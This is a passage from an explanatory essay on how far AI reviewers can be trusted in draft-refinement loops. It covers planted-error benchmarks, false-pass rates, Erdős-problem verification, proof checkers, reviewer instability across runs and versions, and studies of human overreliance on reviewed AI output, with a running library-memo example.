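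The same model flagged 66.4% of those weak papers when it compared papers in pairs and the Elo system from chess turned its choices into scores. But the two methods ranked the papers about equally well. Direct scores correlated with the human scores at 0.42, and Elo scores at 0.41. Most of the difference in how many weak papers they flagged came from where the scores fell on the scale. A loop that stopped once the direct score reached 6 would have accepted nearly 96% of the weak papers without revision.

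Adjusting the threshold is a remedy that needs less computation than running a tournament. Huang and Zhou repeated the test on all 11,513 scored submissions and set each method's threshold so that it rejected the same share of papers as the human reviewers. Direct scoring then agreed with the human decisions slightly more than Elo did, with about a quarter as many model calls. But agreement was still poor, and no method was right more often than rejecting every paper would have been (59.5%).

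Human scores also predicted later citations better than model scores did. Among the 126 papers with usable citation data, the correlation was 0.57 for human reviewers, 0.38 when a model scored five papers together, and 0.24 when it scored them one at a time. Citations are a rough measure of quality. The models in this study were GPT-4o-mini and two open-weight models that are now well behind the frontier, so current models might rank papers much better. Anyone who uses a score to decide when to stop revising should still check how the reviewer scores a few pieces of work known to be weak.

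### Seven hundred open problems

Google DeepMind ran a loop on a much larger set of unfamiliar problems and had people grade the results. In December 2025, the team gave an AI agent called Aletheia all 700 problems then listed as open in a public database of Erdős's unsolved questions, run by the mathematician Thomas Bloom (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*). Aletheia writes a proof in ordinary language, checks it with a model and revises it. Its verifier judged the answer potentially correct for 212 problems.

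Mathematicians then graded those answers. Twelve were too ambiguous to mark right or wrong, often because the question was open-ended. They graded the other 200 as follows.

| Expert verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but for a misread or faulty version of the problem | 50 | 25.0% |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

More than two thirds of these 200 answers were wrong even under the model's interpretation of the question, although all had passed the model's review. The verifier's false-pass rate was at least 22%. If all 488 answers it rejected were wrong, it accepted 137 of 625 wrong answers, which gives that minimum. If some rejected answers were right, or if Aletheia gave no answer to some problems, there were fewer wrong answers in total and the rate was higher. The experts didn't grade the rejected answers, so we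 don't know how many good proofs the verifier rejected.

The figure of 13 out of 700 isn't Aletheia's success rate at proving things, because some of the problems already had published solutions and some had faulty statements. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) makes the more general point that screening by a model, review by experts and checking by a proof checker "support different claims", so their results shouldn't be counted together.

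The 50 answers to the wrong question are the most useful part of the study for someone running a loop. In most cases, Aletheia didn't have the definitions that Bloom's site uses and gave a technical term a different, equally valid meaning. The verifier then accepted a correct proof that answered a question Erdős hadn't asked. A page of definitions in the instructions might have prevented many of these errors.

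Other errors were in the problem statements themselves. For problem 75, Aletheia correctly answered a nontrivial question that the site had copied accurately from one of Erdős's papers. Feng and colleagues learned only after consulting outside experts that Erdős's own wording was flawed. A closer review of the proof could not have uncovered this, because the proof was correct.

Of the 13 answers to the intended problems, five pointed to solutions already in the literature, and three were solutions that Aletheia apparently found by itself but that others had found before. The other five seemed new, although three of them solved only part of a problem. Feng and colleagues had at one stage counted nine new solutions, but the number fell as they searched the literature and showed the answers to other experts. They judged that none of the five would merit a research paper by itself, and that some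 were at the level of exercises for graduate students. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* gives a later count of four new solutions.

Models have improved greatly since December 2025, so the 68.5% is not a good estimate for a current model. Better proofs won't fix faulty questions, though, and a stronger model may just answer those questions more reliably. The slowest part of the human experts' work was finding out whether a solution was already known and whether it addressed the intended question. Checking the proofs took less effort.

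### Open problems with a proof checker

Some AI solutions to open problems have passed a much stricter check than a model's review. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems in January 2026. Harmonic's AI system, Aristotle, then translated the proofs into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

A proof checker can judge a proof unlike any solved example because it rejects every false step, whoever wrote it and however plausible it sounds. If only one attempt in a million is right, the earlier formula for retrying until a test passes implies that a check that accepts 5% of wrong attempts will pass about 50,000 wrong answers for every right one, while a check that accepts none will pass only right answers. With the second check, a less skilled solver needs more time and money, but the answers that pass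 are just as reliable.

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* also lists ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science for which OpenAI released results on 1 August. The results came from its then unreleased model Astra, and all ten had Lean certificates. They show that a model can settle open problems when a strict check is available, but not how often it succeeds, because announcements tend to leave out failed attempts.

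Solving an open problem doesn't always require a model to go far beyond familiar arguments. Feng and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 Pro's solutions to four of the Erdős problems closely followed earlier human arguments. Such proofs can be valid, but they are weaker evidence of how well a model would do on problems for which no similar argument exists.

### What a proof checker leaves open

Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended problem. This is easier for a famous conjecture, whose wording many mathematicians have examined, than for one that few people have discussed.

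*OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark of conjectures from an encyclopedia of number sequences, acknowledges that some of its formal statements are probably wrong and that wrong statements are likely to be easier to settle. Errors can therefore be much more common among the settled statements than in the full collection. Suppose 40 of 1,000 formal statements are wrong, and a model settles half of those 40 and 5% of the other 960. It has then settled 20 wrong statements and 48 right ones, so about 29% of the statements it settled are wrong, compared with 4% of the collection.

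Careful reading can keep this risk low. OEIS Open describes an earlier project in which a person reviewed all 44 conjectures that an AI system had resolved and found no wrong formal statements. Human effort is well spent on the statements of the results that passed, because they are few and short compared with the proofs. The reader should also confirm that the proof has no gaps. Lean lets an author mark an unfinished step with "sorry" and continue, so a finished proof must not contain or depend on a step marked this way.

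A valid proof also doesn't show that the result is new or that anyone needs it. Feng and colleagues point out that formal verification would not have helped with their hardest tasks, interpreting the problems and searching the literature, both of which experts had to do.

Many problems have no convenient check. The answer to some mathematical questions is an object with certain properties, and a short program can test whether a proposed object has them. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) notes that the vast majority of open problems require a proof of a general statement, which such a program can't test. Even purpose-built programs can be unreliable, and two problems were removed from one benchmark in July 2026 for that reason. Lean can check proofs of general statements, but people have translated only a small part of research mathematics into it, which limits the earlier results that a formal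 proof can use.

Expert referees can judge proofs written in ordinary language, but this takes considerable work. FrontierMath Erdős describes one assessment in which 30 referees reviewed 39 submissions, with two or three assigned to each. Their verdicts were more nuanced than a pass or fail but also more subjective, and the review has to be repeated for every new AI system.

Outside mathematics, there is often no formal statement for a program to check. A program can check the subtraction that gives the memo its 18 points, but not the assumption that the library counted visitors the same way in both years, unless somebody thinks to write that assumption down.

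### A procedure for unfamiliar work

Most documents mix familiar and unfamiliar claims, so the first step is to separate them. In the memo, the 20% rise and the national figure are familiar, and the usual arithmetic and sources lenses can check them. The claim that the longer hours brought in the extra visitors is unfamiliar. When it's unclear whether a claim is familiar to the model, a reviewer can ask several fresh sessions the same question without showing them the draft. Widely different answers are a good reason to treat the claim as unfamiliar, while agreement is weaker evidence that it is familiar.

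Before the loop begins, each unfamiliar claim needs a written question with its terms defined. Somebody who knows the subject should read the question before the first round, because a misreading is much easier to correct then than after three rounds. For the memo, the question might be how many more visits the library had on Saturdays in June because of the longer hours. Defining a "visit" means deciding whether small children count, and a staff member considering this would probably remember that the old door sensor missed them.

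The next step is to look for an outside check on each unfamiliar claim. Even a partial check, such as the library's weekday counts, is more useful than another opinion on the memo's reasoning.

Users can also test the loop on a solved problem of the same kind. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) does this for research mathematics by keeping recently solved problems as a separate test of whether models can rediscover the answers. The solution should be recent or unpublished, so that the model is unlikely to have learned it in training, and the loop should have no way to look it up. The known solution also needs checking, because it may be wrong. *OpenFrontiers* removed one problem after an audit found a fault in the preprint that was supposed to have solved it.

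Staff could test the loop on problems whose answers the library already knows. Last June, when the old hours still applied, Saturday visits averaged 1,840. Staff could give the loop only the counts up to last May, ask it to estimate June's average, and compare the answer with 1,840. They could repeat this for other months before the change. One success would mean little, because a loop that is right half the time has a 50% chance of it. The same loop has a 12.5% chance of getting three out of three and a 3% chance of getting five out of five.

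The errors in these trials also help interpret the final estimate. The library counted 2,208 visits on an average Saturday this June, 331 more than the roughly 1,877 it would have expected if visits had grown at the national rate of 2%. If the loop's estimates for earlier months were typically wrong by 300 visits, the gap is weak evidence that the longer hours had an effect, but if they were typically wrong by 30, something almost certainly changed. The trials still wouldn't reveal the effect of the new sensor, because all the test months used the old one. A solved problem tests the loop only on the difficulties it shares with the unfamiliar one. Planting errors in the solved problem can also test the reviewers.

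When there is no outside check and no comparable solved problem, an expert needs to check the claim. Asking them to read the whole report and say whether it looks right is a poor use of their time. The Erdős study suggests asking instead whether the answer addresses the problem as intended, whether someone has already solved it, and which assumption is most doubtful. Feng and colleagues also saved their specialists' time by having other mathematicians reject the plainly wrong answers first, which left 27 candidates for close study.

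One expert's quick opinion can be unreliable too, as the 53% agreement in TASTE suggests. For an important decision, it is better to have two people judge the work separately, state their confidence, then discuss their disagreements and revise their judgments. In TASTE, discussion often revealed simple causes for the disagreements, such as one researcher misreading the plan or not knowing about earlier work.

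If the library can't find such a person before the council meets, the memo should report that Saturday visits rose by 20% and that the library doesn't yet know how much of the rise came from the longer hours.

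## What a clean review is worth

Suppose the library revises its memo once more, and a reviewer reports no problems with the new version. How much this should reassure the council depends on how likely the same reviewer would be to report problems with a bad memo. If it would probably report none there either, the clean review is almost no evidence that the memo is good.

### Measuring two pass rates

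To measure what a clean review is worth, you need to know how often the reviewers pass correct work and how often they pass incorrect work. The library could take 40 old memos that an auditor has confirmed and plant one error in a copy of each. The reviewers would then read all 80 with their usual instructions, using a fresh session for each memo. If they gave a clean review to 38 of the correct memos and 16 of the altered ones, their pass rates would be 95% for correct work and 40% for incorrect work.

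The calculation also needs a starting figure, the share of drafts that are right before this review. Checking a sample of earlier drafts thoroughly would supply one. Suppose it is 70%. Of 1,000 such drafts, 700 are right and 665 of those pass, while 300 are wrong and 120 of those pass. So 665 of the 785 drafts with a clean review are right, or 85%. In general,

confidence after a clean review = *a* × *r* / (*a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *w*)

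where *a* is the share of drafts that start out right, *r* the pass rate for right work and *w* the pass rate for wrong work.

If only 30% of drafts start out right, as may happen on an unfamiliar problem, the same clean review gives just 50% confidence that the draft is right. The 85% figure is also uncertain because the test is small. With 16 passes out of 40, the true pass rate for wrong work could be from about 26% to 55%, so the 85% could be anywhere from 80% to 90%.

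The sound memos are necessary because a reviewer that objects to everything would catch every planted error. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, had four current models review 200 articles that journals such as *Nature* and *Science* had already published. The models recommended major revision or rejection in 605 of 800 reviews. One model did so for 17.5% of the articles and another for all of them. When Hamroun planted one flaw in each article, the models detected between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws. Published articles can have real faults, so some of the harsh verdicts were probably right. But if a model recommends major revision or rejection for every article, its verdict can't help a reader tell sound articles from flawed ones.

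### A benchmark with 357 planted errors

The most detailed test of this kind is *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, November 2026). It used 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers, all too recent for the models to have seen in training. A model planted four types of error: misreported citations, inconsistent numbers, faulty mathematics, and general problems such as an abstract that contradicts the results. Each type had subtle, clear and blatant forms. The reviewers read one clean copy of every paper and three damaged copies, which usually had four errors each.

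The table shows five of the twelve reviewers, all given much the same detailed instructions. The first three are single calls to a model without tools. Claude Code ran Claude Opus 4.7 with tools. Skepthical, the team's own system, combines models from three developers and has to open cited papers and run calculations. Each cell gives the percentage for astrophysics, then for machine learning.

| Reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All errors found | Findings on clean copies judged false |
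|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21 / 58 | 79 / 84 | 55 / 78 | 58 / 69 | 53 / 72 | 5.2 / 11.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 18 / 58 | 80 / 91 | 76 / 91 | 73 / 84 | 61 / 81 | 3.4 / 13.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 / 27 | 58 / 58 | 45 / 62 | 36 / 58 | 37 / 51 | 5.6 / 22.7 |
| Claude Code | 27 / 60 | 91 / 87 | 71 / 71 | 56 / 76 | 61 / 73 | 3.5 / 6.8 |
| Skepthical | 47 / 53 | 80 / 91 | 74 / 78 | 82 / 84 | 71 / 77 | 2.8 / 4.0 |

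The choice of model mattered most when the instructions were short. Given a one-sentence request for a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the astrophysics errors, Claude 36.7% and Gemini 11.9%. Two small models trained specially to review papers found less than 3% of the errors in either field, so a clean review from either would be almost no evidence that a paper is free of errors.

With the one-sentence request, Claude Code found 29% of the astrophysics errors and ran no calculations. With the detailed instructions, it found 61% and wrote 21 scripts to check the numbers and the mathematics. It could have downloaded the cited papers in either case but never did. Skepthical is built to open them, which probably explains its lead on astrophysics citations. That lead disappears in machine learning, apparently because the models have learned enough of the literature to catch many misreported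 citations from memory. Making the reviewer open each source therefore matters most in fields whose literature the model has learned less well.

A single detection rate for all errors would hide how hard some blatant ones were to find. Ten of the reviewers caught, on average, only 24% of the blatant citation errors in astrophysics, such as a sentence that reverses the cited paper's conclusion. Among general problems in machine learning, nine reviewers caught 71% of the subtle ones, mostly typos and notation slips, but only 45% of the clear ones, which included contradictions between a paper's methods and its results.

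The false-alarm column shows false alarms as a share of findings rather than of papers, so it doesn't show how often correct work passes, and it can mislead. On the clean machine-learning papers, the detailed instructions cut GPT-5.5's false alarms from 12 to 9, but the rate rose from 9% to 13% because its findings fell from 131 to 69. Skepthical's 2.8% comes from 106 findings on 15 astrophysics papers, about seven per paper. Many of these may be real, since the "clean" copies are ordinary preprints with their own faults. But a reviewer that reports seven findings on an untouched paper will hardly ever give a clean review. Anyone using it has to define a pass differently, perhaps as no confirmed finding above minor severity, and measure the pass rates for that definition.

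Findings about mathematics deserve the most suspicion. Across the stronger reviewers, 30% of them were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of findings about general problems. A 471-word version of the instructions gave most of the improvement in detection over the one-sentence request. But in astrophysics it raised the share of false findings from the three single models to between 17% and 27%, mostly because of false findings about mathematics.

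A panel of models decided which errors each review had found. One of the researchers checked the panel's decisions for one paper and agreed with 127 of 132. In the other five, the panel had credited a detection that the researcher rejected. The judges of false alarms agreed with each other much less, and nobody compared their decisions with a person's. Newer versions of all three models have since come out, so the ranking may be out of date.

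The method is cheap enough to copy. Planting the 177 astrophysics errors cost 87 cents, and the model fees for the whole benchmark were about $930, mostly for running and judging the reviews.

### Errors that nobody thinks to plant

Somebody has to think of a planted error and be able to write it into the text. In the benchmark, each error was a single edit to a passage that occurred only once, so the rest of the paper often contradicted it. For example, when one abstract's 14 dwarf galaxies became 140, the body still listed 14. A reviewer can catch this by comparing the two passages. Nobody could have planted the library's sensor error that way, because the memo had no sentence about the counting method to edit, and anyone who knew enough to plant it would already have known to phone the library.

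Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, accepts that AI is good at spotting errors, but finds that tests with planted errors have "little in common with typical paper review in life sciences." The AI reviewing system at the AAAI-26 conference, for example, caught significantly more planted errors than a plain model did, and survey respondents preferred its reviews to human ones on technical accuracy, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026). But Li points out that the top three weaknesses of the AI reviews in that survey were poor big-picture judgement, nitpicking and excessive length.

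In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) found AI reviews better than those of well-paid experts on every measure they could construct. Li objects that ChatGPT did part of the judging, and that the editors who compared the reviews hadn't read the papers as closely as a reviewer would. Even if King and Worthington are right, we can't tell from their result how often a clean review is wrong, because an AI reviewer could be better than a human one and still pass 40% of wrong work.

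Planted errors are more realistic if some are omissions. One could delete a caveat, a control group or the description of how the data were collected, and see whether any reviewer notes that it is missing. Having a subject specialist plant some of the errors also helps, since a model will tend to plant the kinds that models generate. Even then, the detection rate for planted errors is best treated as an upper limit on the rate for real ones.

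### Replaying past incidents

Past mistakes are a better source of test cases than imagined ones. The Claude Code team already watches its incidents closely. It is trying to reduce the time people spend on review, and Wang describes reverts and incidents as the guardrail. If either rises, the team has only moved work from reviewing to repairing.

According to paddo, the team also tests changes to its reviewer on these incidents. The software company Tenki describes one such test, citing Anthropic's own report on a caching bug in its software. Anthropic reran its review tool on the changes that had introduced the bug. Claude Opus 4.7 found it when given the full code repository, but Opus 4.6 didn't. A result on one bug doesn't show how much better the newer model is in general.

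A replay has to recreate what the reviewer could have known at the time, so it should restore the code or draft as it stood before the failure and leave out the fix, the incident report and any later discussion. A vague warning about caching shouldn't count as a success, because preventing the incident would have required the reviewer to name the actual fault. The test should also include harmless changes from the same period, so that a reviewer can't score well by objecting to everything. For the library, an incident is any memo it later had to correct. The memo with the new sensor would be a good first case, provided the reviewer can see whatever records would have revealed the sensor.

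One danger is that the model remembers the case. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the titles of 60 papers that a conference had accepted or rejected, or that their authors had withdrawn. The model recognised 28 and named the right first author in all 27 cases where it gave a name. It recognised none of 20 invented titles. A well-known software failure could be just as familiar, so private or very recent incidents make better tests.

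Another danger is tuning the reviewer to a short list of incidents. If a change raises its score from six incidents out of ten to seven, the extra one may be luck, and after many such changes the reviewer may suit those ten incidents and little else. Setting aside a few incidents for occasional tests guards against this. The list is also biased, because it contains only faults that got past the earlier checks and were noticed later. This makes it good for exposing blind spots, but it can't include mistakes the library hasn't discovered.

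### Repeats and new versions

A reviewer may change its verdict even when the work hasn't changed. In *Can We Believe AI Peer Review?*, Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland had models review 200 conference papers ten times each under identical conditions, producing nearly 14,000 reviews. Voss (2026), in *56.5% Score Drift*, reports that the most consistent model, GPT-6 Sol, gave the same score all ten times for 56.5% of the papers. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did so for only about a third. Depending on the model, the scores stayed within one point of each other for 91.5% to 100% of the papers.

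Ten identical scores in a row is a demanding standard, so the 56.5% may be a less serious failure than Voss takes it to be. The result is compatible with a reviewer that departs from its usual score about once in 18 reviews. If that rate were the same for every paper, the reviewer would give ten identical scores to about 57% of them. Real papers differ, and the changes probably concentrate on those near the boundary between two scores, which matters a good deal if that boundary decides whether a loop stops.

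It takes little work to measure how often a clean review turns into one with findings when the review is repeated. Before comparing scores in *Style over Substance?*, Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had each of their models review the same ten papers ten times. Anyone running a review loop can do the same with a few old drafts.

Unstable verdicts also make it easy to get a clean review by trying again. Suppose a reviewer passes 40% of wrong drafts, its verdicts vary independently from run to run, and somebody reruns it on the same draft until it finds nothing. Within five runs, 92% of wrong drafts will get a clean review, and so will nearly all the right ones. A reader who hears only about the clean review should be about 72% confident that the draft is right, barely more than the 70% at the start. The record of a loop should therefore include every review of the final version.

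Replacing the model can change many more verdicts than rerunning it. Guo had twenty models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic review submissions to ICLR 2027 before the conference announced its decisions. On 183 randomly chosen papers, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, favoured accepting 62%, while Opus 5.5, released in September, favoured accepting 10%. On 60 papers, Gemini 3.8 Flash favoured accepting 68% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen 15%. No paper moved from reject to accept in either comparison. Rerunning any of these four models on about 24 papers changed the verdict on one to five of them.

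Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 still disagreed after being told that the conference accepts about 30% of submissions. On a smaller set of papers, Opus 4.6 favoured 92% and Opus 5.5 about 12%. A fixed score would therefore be a poor stopping rule, as with Huang and Zhou's models. The two versions agreed more on which papers were best, with a correlation of 0.73 between their rankings of 57 papers.

Opus 5.5 also found more to criticise than the older Opus 4.6, listing a median of 27 weaknesses per paper compared with 12. Another model had rewritten the critiques in a neutral form before the weaknesses were counted. A different model judged that the paper's text supported 83% of Opus 5.5's points and 87% of Opus 4.6's. So most of the extra points had some basis, though many may not have mattered.

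So in a refinement loop, a reviewer's pass rates apply only to the model version that was tested. Suppose an update makes the library's reviewer stricter, so that it passes 60% of correct work and 5% of wrong work. A clean review would then justify 97% confidence instead of 85%, but the reviewer would fail four in ten correct drafts. The library could detect this change only by repeating the test with the 80 memos.

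### Estimating how many defects remain

Reviewers' lists of findings can also help estimate how many defects they missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking the fish in one catch, releasing them, and checking what share of a second catch is marked. This method, called capture–recapture, can be applied to defects by comparing the findings of two review lenses.

Suppose one lens finds 12 confirmed defects, another finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second lens found half of the first one's defects. If it also found half of all the defects, then its 10 are half of 20. In general,

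estimated total = defects found by the first × defects found by the second / defects found by both

The two lists contain 16 different defects (12 + 10 − 6), so about 4 of the 20 remain unseen.

The planted errors provide a test of the formula because their true number is known. Of the 45 citation errors in the astrophysics papers, Skepthical found 21 and Claude Code found 12. Zubeldia and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.04 between the two systems' detections of such errors, which implies that both found about 6 of the same errors. The formula therefore estimates 42 errors in total, close to the true 45.

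The formula does much worse on all the astrophysics errors together. Skepthical found about 125 of the 177 and Claude Code about 108. Their correlation of 0.27 implies that about 87 of these were the same, so the formula estimates 155 errors in total. The two systems had found about 146 different errors between them, so the formula predicts 9 more, but 31 remained. Both systems caught numerical errors more often than citation errors. This made their lists overlap more than they would by chance, and a larger overlap lowers the formula's estimate. Estimating each type of error separately reduces this problem.

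A shared blind spot makes the estimate too low in the same way. If the draft has five more defects that can't be found through either lens, nine remain instead of four, but the lists look the same. False alarms raise the estimate. If each list includes two that aren't on the other, the real counts are 10 and 8, and the estimated total falls from 20 to about 13. Narrow lenses can also inflate it, since an arithmetic reviewer and a clarity reviewer will share few findings however thorough they are. The method works best with confirmed findings from two reviewers who had the same broad task and worked separately.

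The estimate is very uncertain when the counts are small. If the draft had 30 defects, two independent reviews that found 12 and 10 of them would still share six or more about 12% of the time. When both reviews are clean, the formula gives no estimate, just when the loop is about to stop. The formula is more useful in the first round. If the estimate then is that many defects remain, and the next reviews find almost nothing, the reviewers are probably missing them.

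### Several clean reviews in a row

Five clean reviews would be much more convincing than one if the reviews were independent. Each clean one would multiply the odds that the work is right by 0.95 / 0.40, or about 2.4, so the library's 70% would rise to 85% after one and 99.4% after five.

Now suppose that 30% of wrong results contain only errors that no reviewer can see. Reviewers pass these 95% of the time, as often as they pass right results. If they still pass 40% of wrong results overall, they must pass about 16% of the other wrong results. The first clean review is worth the same as before, but later ones are worth much less.

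| Clean reviews of the same version | Confidence if the reviews are independent | Confidence with the shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 1 | 84.7% | 84.7% |
| 2 | 92.9% | 87.9% |
| 3 | 96.9% | 88.5% |
| 5 | 99.4% | 88.6% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 88.6% |

Of 1,000 drafts, 700 are right, and 542 of those get five clean reviews. Another 90 are wrong in ways that no reviewer can see, and 70 of those get five clean reviews too. The reviewers catch practically all of the other 210. That leaves 542 right drafts out of 612, or about 89%. Further reviews remove right drafts and invisibly wrong ones at the same rate, so the confidence stays where it is. The highest confidence that clean reviews can give is

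limit = *a* / (*a* + (1 − *a*) × *b*)

where *b* is the share of wrong results that no reviewer can see. With *b* at 10% the limit is 96%, and with *b* at 50% it is 82%.

More reviews also bring more false alarms. Only 77% of correct drafts would pass five reviews in a row, and the rest would go back to a reviser who might damage them. Every edit restarts the count of consecutive clean reviews.

Planted errors can't be used to estimate *b*, since whoever plants an error can see it, but past incidents can give a rough estimate. The library could run its reviewers ten times on each of 20 memos that turned out to be wrong. If the reviewers never find the real fault in six of those memos, *b* is about 30%. This may be too high, because incidents are mistakes that earlier checks missed, or too low, because the list omits mistakes that nobody has noticed. Given how much the errors of different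 models overlap, it would be unwise to assume that *b* is close to zero.

A check that doesn't share the reviewers' blind spot can raise the confidence above the limit. Suppose the library has its five clean reviews and then asks the staff how they counted visitors in both years. Suppose also that this check, like each review, passes 95% of right memos and 40% of wrong ones, but is as likely to catch an error no model could have seen as any other. If the memo passes, the confidence rises from 89% to 95%.

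## Why people trust reviewed work too much

Five clean reviews in a row justify about 89% confidence in a memo, given the pass rates and shared blind spot assumed for the library's reviewers. A council member who hears that the memo passed five reviews will probably be more confident than that. Most of the evidence on this kind of trust comes from experiments where people judged single answers or a single set of advice. None of the experiments described here followed a person through a refinement loop, so applying their results to loops is an inference.

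### How a loop raises confidence

Repeated review tends to remove the visible flaws first, but those flaws can lead readers to look for other errors. Someone who spots two typos and a missing source in a memo may go on to check its figures. Suppose a draft has 20 flaws that any reader would notice and five errors that only a check would reveal. If review fixes all 20 flaws and one of the errors, four errors remain and readers have no visible reason to look for them. Programmers seem to have this problem already. According to LeadDev's *Use of AI has us creating more code than we can review* (2026), bugs in AI-written code are harder to spot because the code looks so polished.

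A long record of fixed defects may just mean that the draft was poor, but many readers would see it as a sign of thoroughness and find it more reassuring than a short one. The document with the longer record is probably the worse of the two. If reviewers find 60% of the defects in whatever they read, and they fixed 30 real defects, the draft probably had about 50 and about 20 remain. If they fixed three, probably about two remain.

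People can also mistake several reviews for several independent opinions. One model may have written all the reports headed "arithmetic", "sources" and "clarity", even though they read like the work of three specialists. Even the nine models in Kohli's panel, which came from seven different families, were equivalent to only about two independent judges.

Finally, a person who has approved three uneventful rounds may only skim the fourth, even though any revision can spoil something that was right before. Having more work to review makes this worse. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) cites data from the software company Faros AI in which merges without any review rose 31.3% as teams went from low to high use of AI. Osmani says this happened because reviewers couldn't keep up, not because anyone decided to stop reviewing. Faros sells to these teams, and its figure doesn't measure how closely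 people read later versions of work they have already approved.

### Checking an answer one already believes

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (AAAI-26, 2026) tested whether people without expertise could catch a model's mistakes if they had time to look. They gave each of 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For every question, participants estimated which answer was right, then saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, knowing that it was usually but not always right. After about 20 minutes of online research without AI, they gave a final estimate.

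GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly. Participants each spent about 16 hours searching and then answered 73% or 74% correctly, depending on the group. On average, they did no better than if they had accepted every answer without checking it. Their confidence in GPT-4's answers rose during the research even when the answers were wrong, though it rose more when the answers were right.

One participant researched a wrong answer, became more confident in it, and wrote, "There [was] no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI." People can likewise put too much trust in a review that finds no problems.

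About half of the participants also received six questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. They scored 73% and the rest scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the 12 cases where GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts judged that only 39% of the questions it suggested were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Someone reading a refined memo may get similarly little help if the model picks the points to check. This is an inference, but it is a reason to have someone who knows the subject pick them.

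An earlier study by Bowman and colleagues (2022) was more encouraging. People who talked with a model answered more questions correctly than people or the model did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that, on factual questions, people did best when they didn't consult the model, and wrong answers were more common in longer conversations. Harder questions probably led to longer conversations, which would explain part of this. But the pattern also fits people answering the questions they know and accepting the model's answers to the rest. That strategy can raise the joint score even if nobody catches any of the model's errors.

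GPT-4 is an old model, and these were hard questions for laypeople. An expert would probably have caught more errors. Still, the laypeople were in a similar position to a manager who has an afternoon to check a refined report on an unfamiliar subject.

### Longer and more fluent explanations

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people read a model's explanations of its answers and estimate how likely the answers were to be right. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. People judged the answers more accurately when the explanation's wording matched the model's internal confidence, for example by expressing doubt when that confidence was low.

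Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested whether the tone of an explanation matters. They asked 320 people to predict either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a short table of facts and GPT-4o's prediction. One group saw nothing else. The other three also read an explanation, which was neutral for one group, persuasive for another and extremely persuasive for the third.

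Accuracy was about the same in all four groups. People followed the prediction significantly more often with the neutral explanation than with none, but the extremely persuasive explanation had less effect. In an exploratory analysis, much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. People may therefore accept a calm explanation more often than a sales pitch, and repeated editing for clarity and tone tends to produce a calm one.

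Other experiments have had mixed results. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people's average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 when they saw explanations after the AI's predictions, but their accuracy didn't improve. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), average confidence was 5.78 out of 7 without explanations, 5.78 with one kind of explanation and 5.70 with another. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), people who tried a scheduling tool liked its explanations and spent more time looking at them, but didn't accept more of its advice.

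So explanations don't always increase trust, and they don't seem to improve accuracy much either, which is the usual reason for providing them. A log of review rounds isn't quite an explanation, so people may react to it differently. But it gives them more to read in support of the result, so the length effect that Steyvers and colleagues found is a good reason not to put forty pages of review reports in front of a memo.

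### When every reviewer agrees

Tsuchiya and Baba (*More Isn't Always Better*, 2026) studied how people use advice from several AI systems. In the main part of their experiment, 260 people each made 50 predictions about income, reoffending or dating. They first answered alone, then saw the predictions and reasons of one, three or five AI advisers, and gave a final answer. Every adviser was right 70% of the time.

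The table shows how often people who were right at first kept their answer when most of their three advisers were wrong.

| Prediction | All three advisers agreed | One adviser disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% |

When one adviser dissented, people were much more likely to stand by a right answer. They were more confident when the advisers all agreed and less confident when they disagreed. Tsuchiya and Baba didn't control which cases the advisers agreed on, so some of the difference may come from the cases themselves.

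Following a unanimous panel was still reasonable, because such panels were usually right. People with three advisers were more accurate than people with one on income (73.7% against 70.6%) and dating, but not reliably more accurate on reoffending. Having five advisers did not improve accuracy further.

These advisers were simple statistical models trained on different samples of the data, so they were partly independent. Copies of one language model can agree because they share a mistake, and a reader can't tell that from their verdicts. It is also an inference that people would react to a review panel as they did to these advisers. If they do, merging all the reviews into one verdict hides disagreement that would have been a useful warning. When the sorting step can't settle a dissenting finding, whoever makes the decision should still see it.

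### What programmers report

In a November 2026 survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). The survey had 377 respondents in the United States and Europe, and 325 of them finished it. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits if people believe code review is in crisis.

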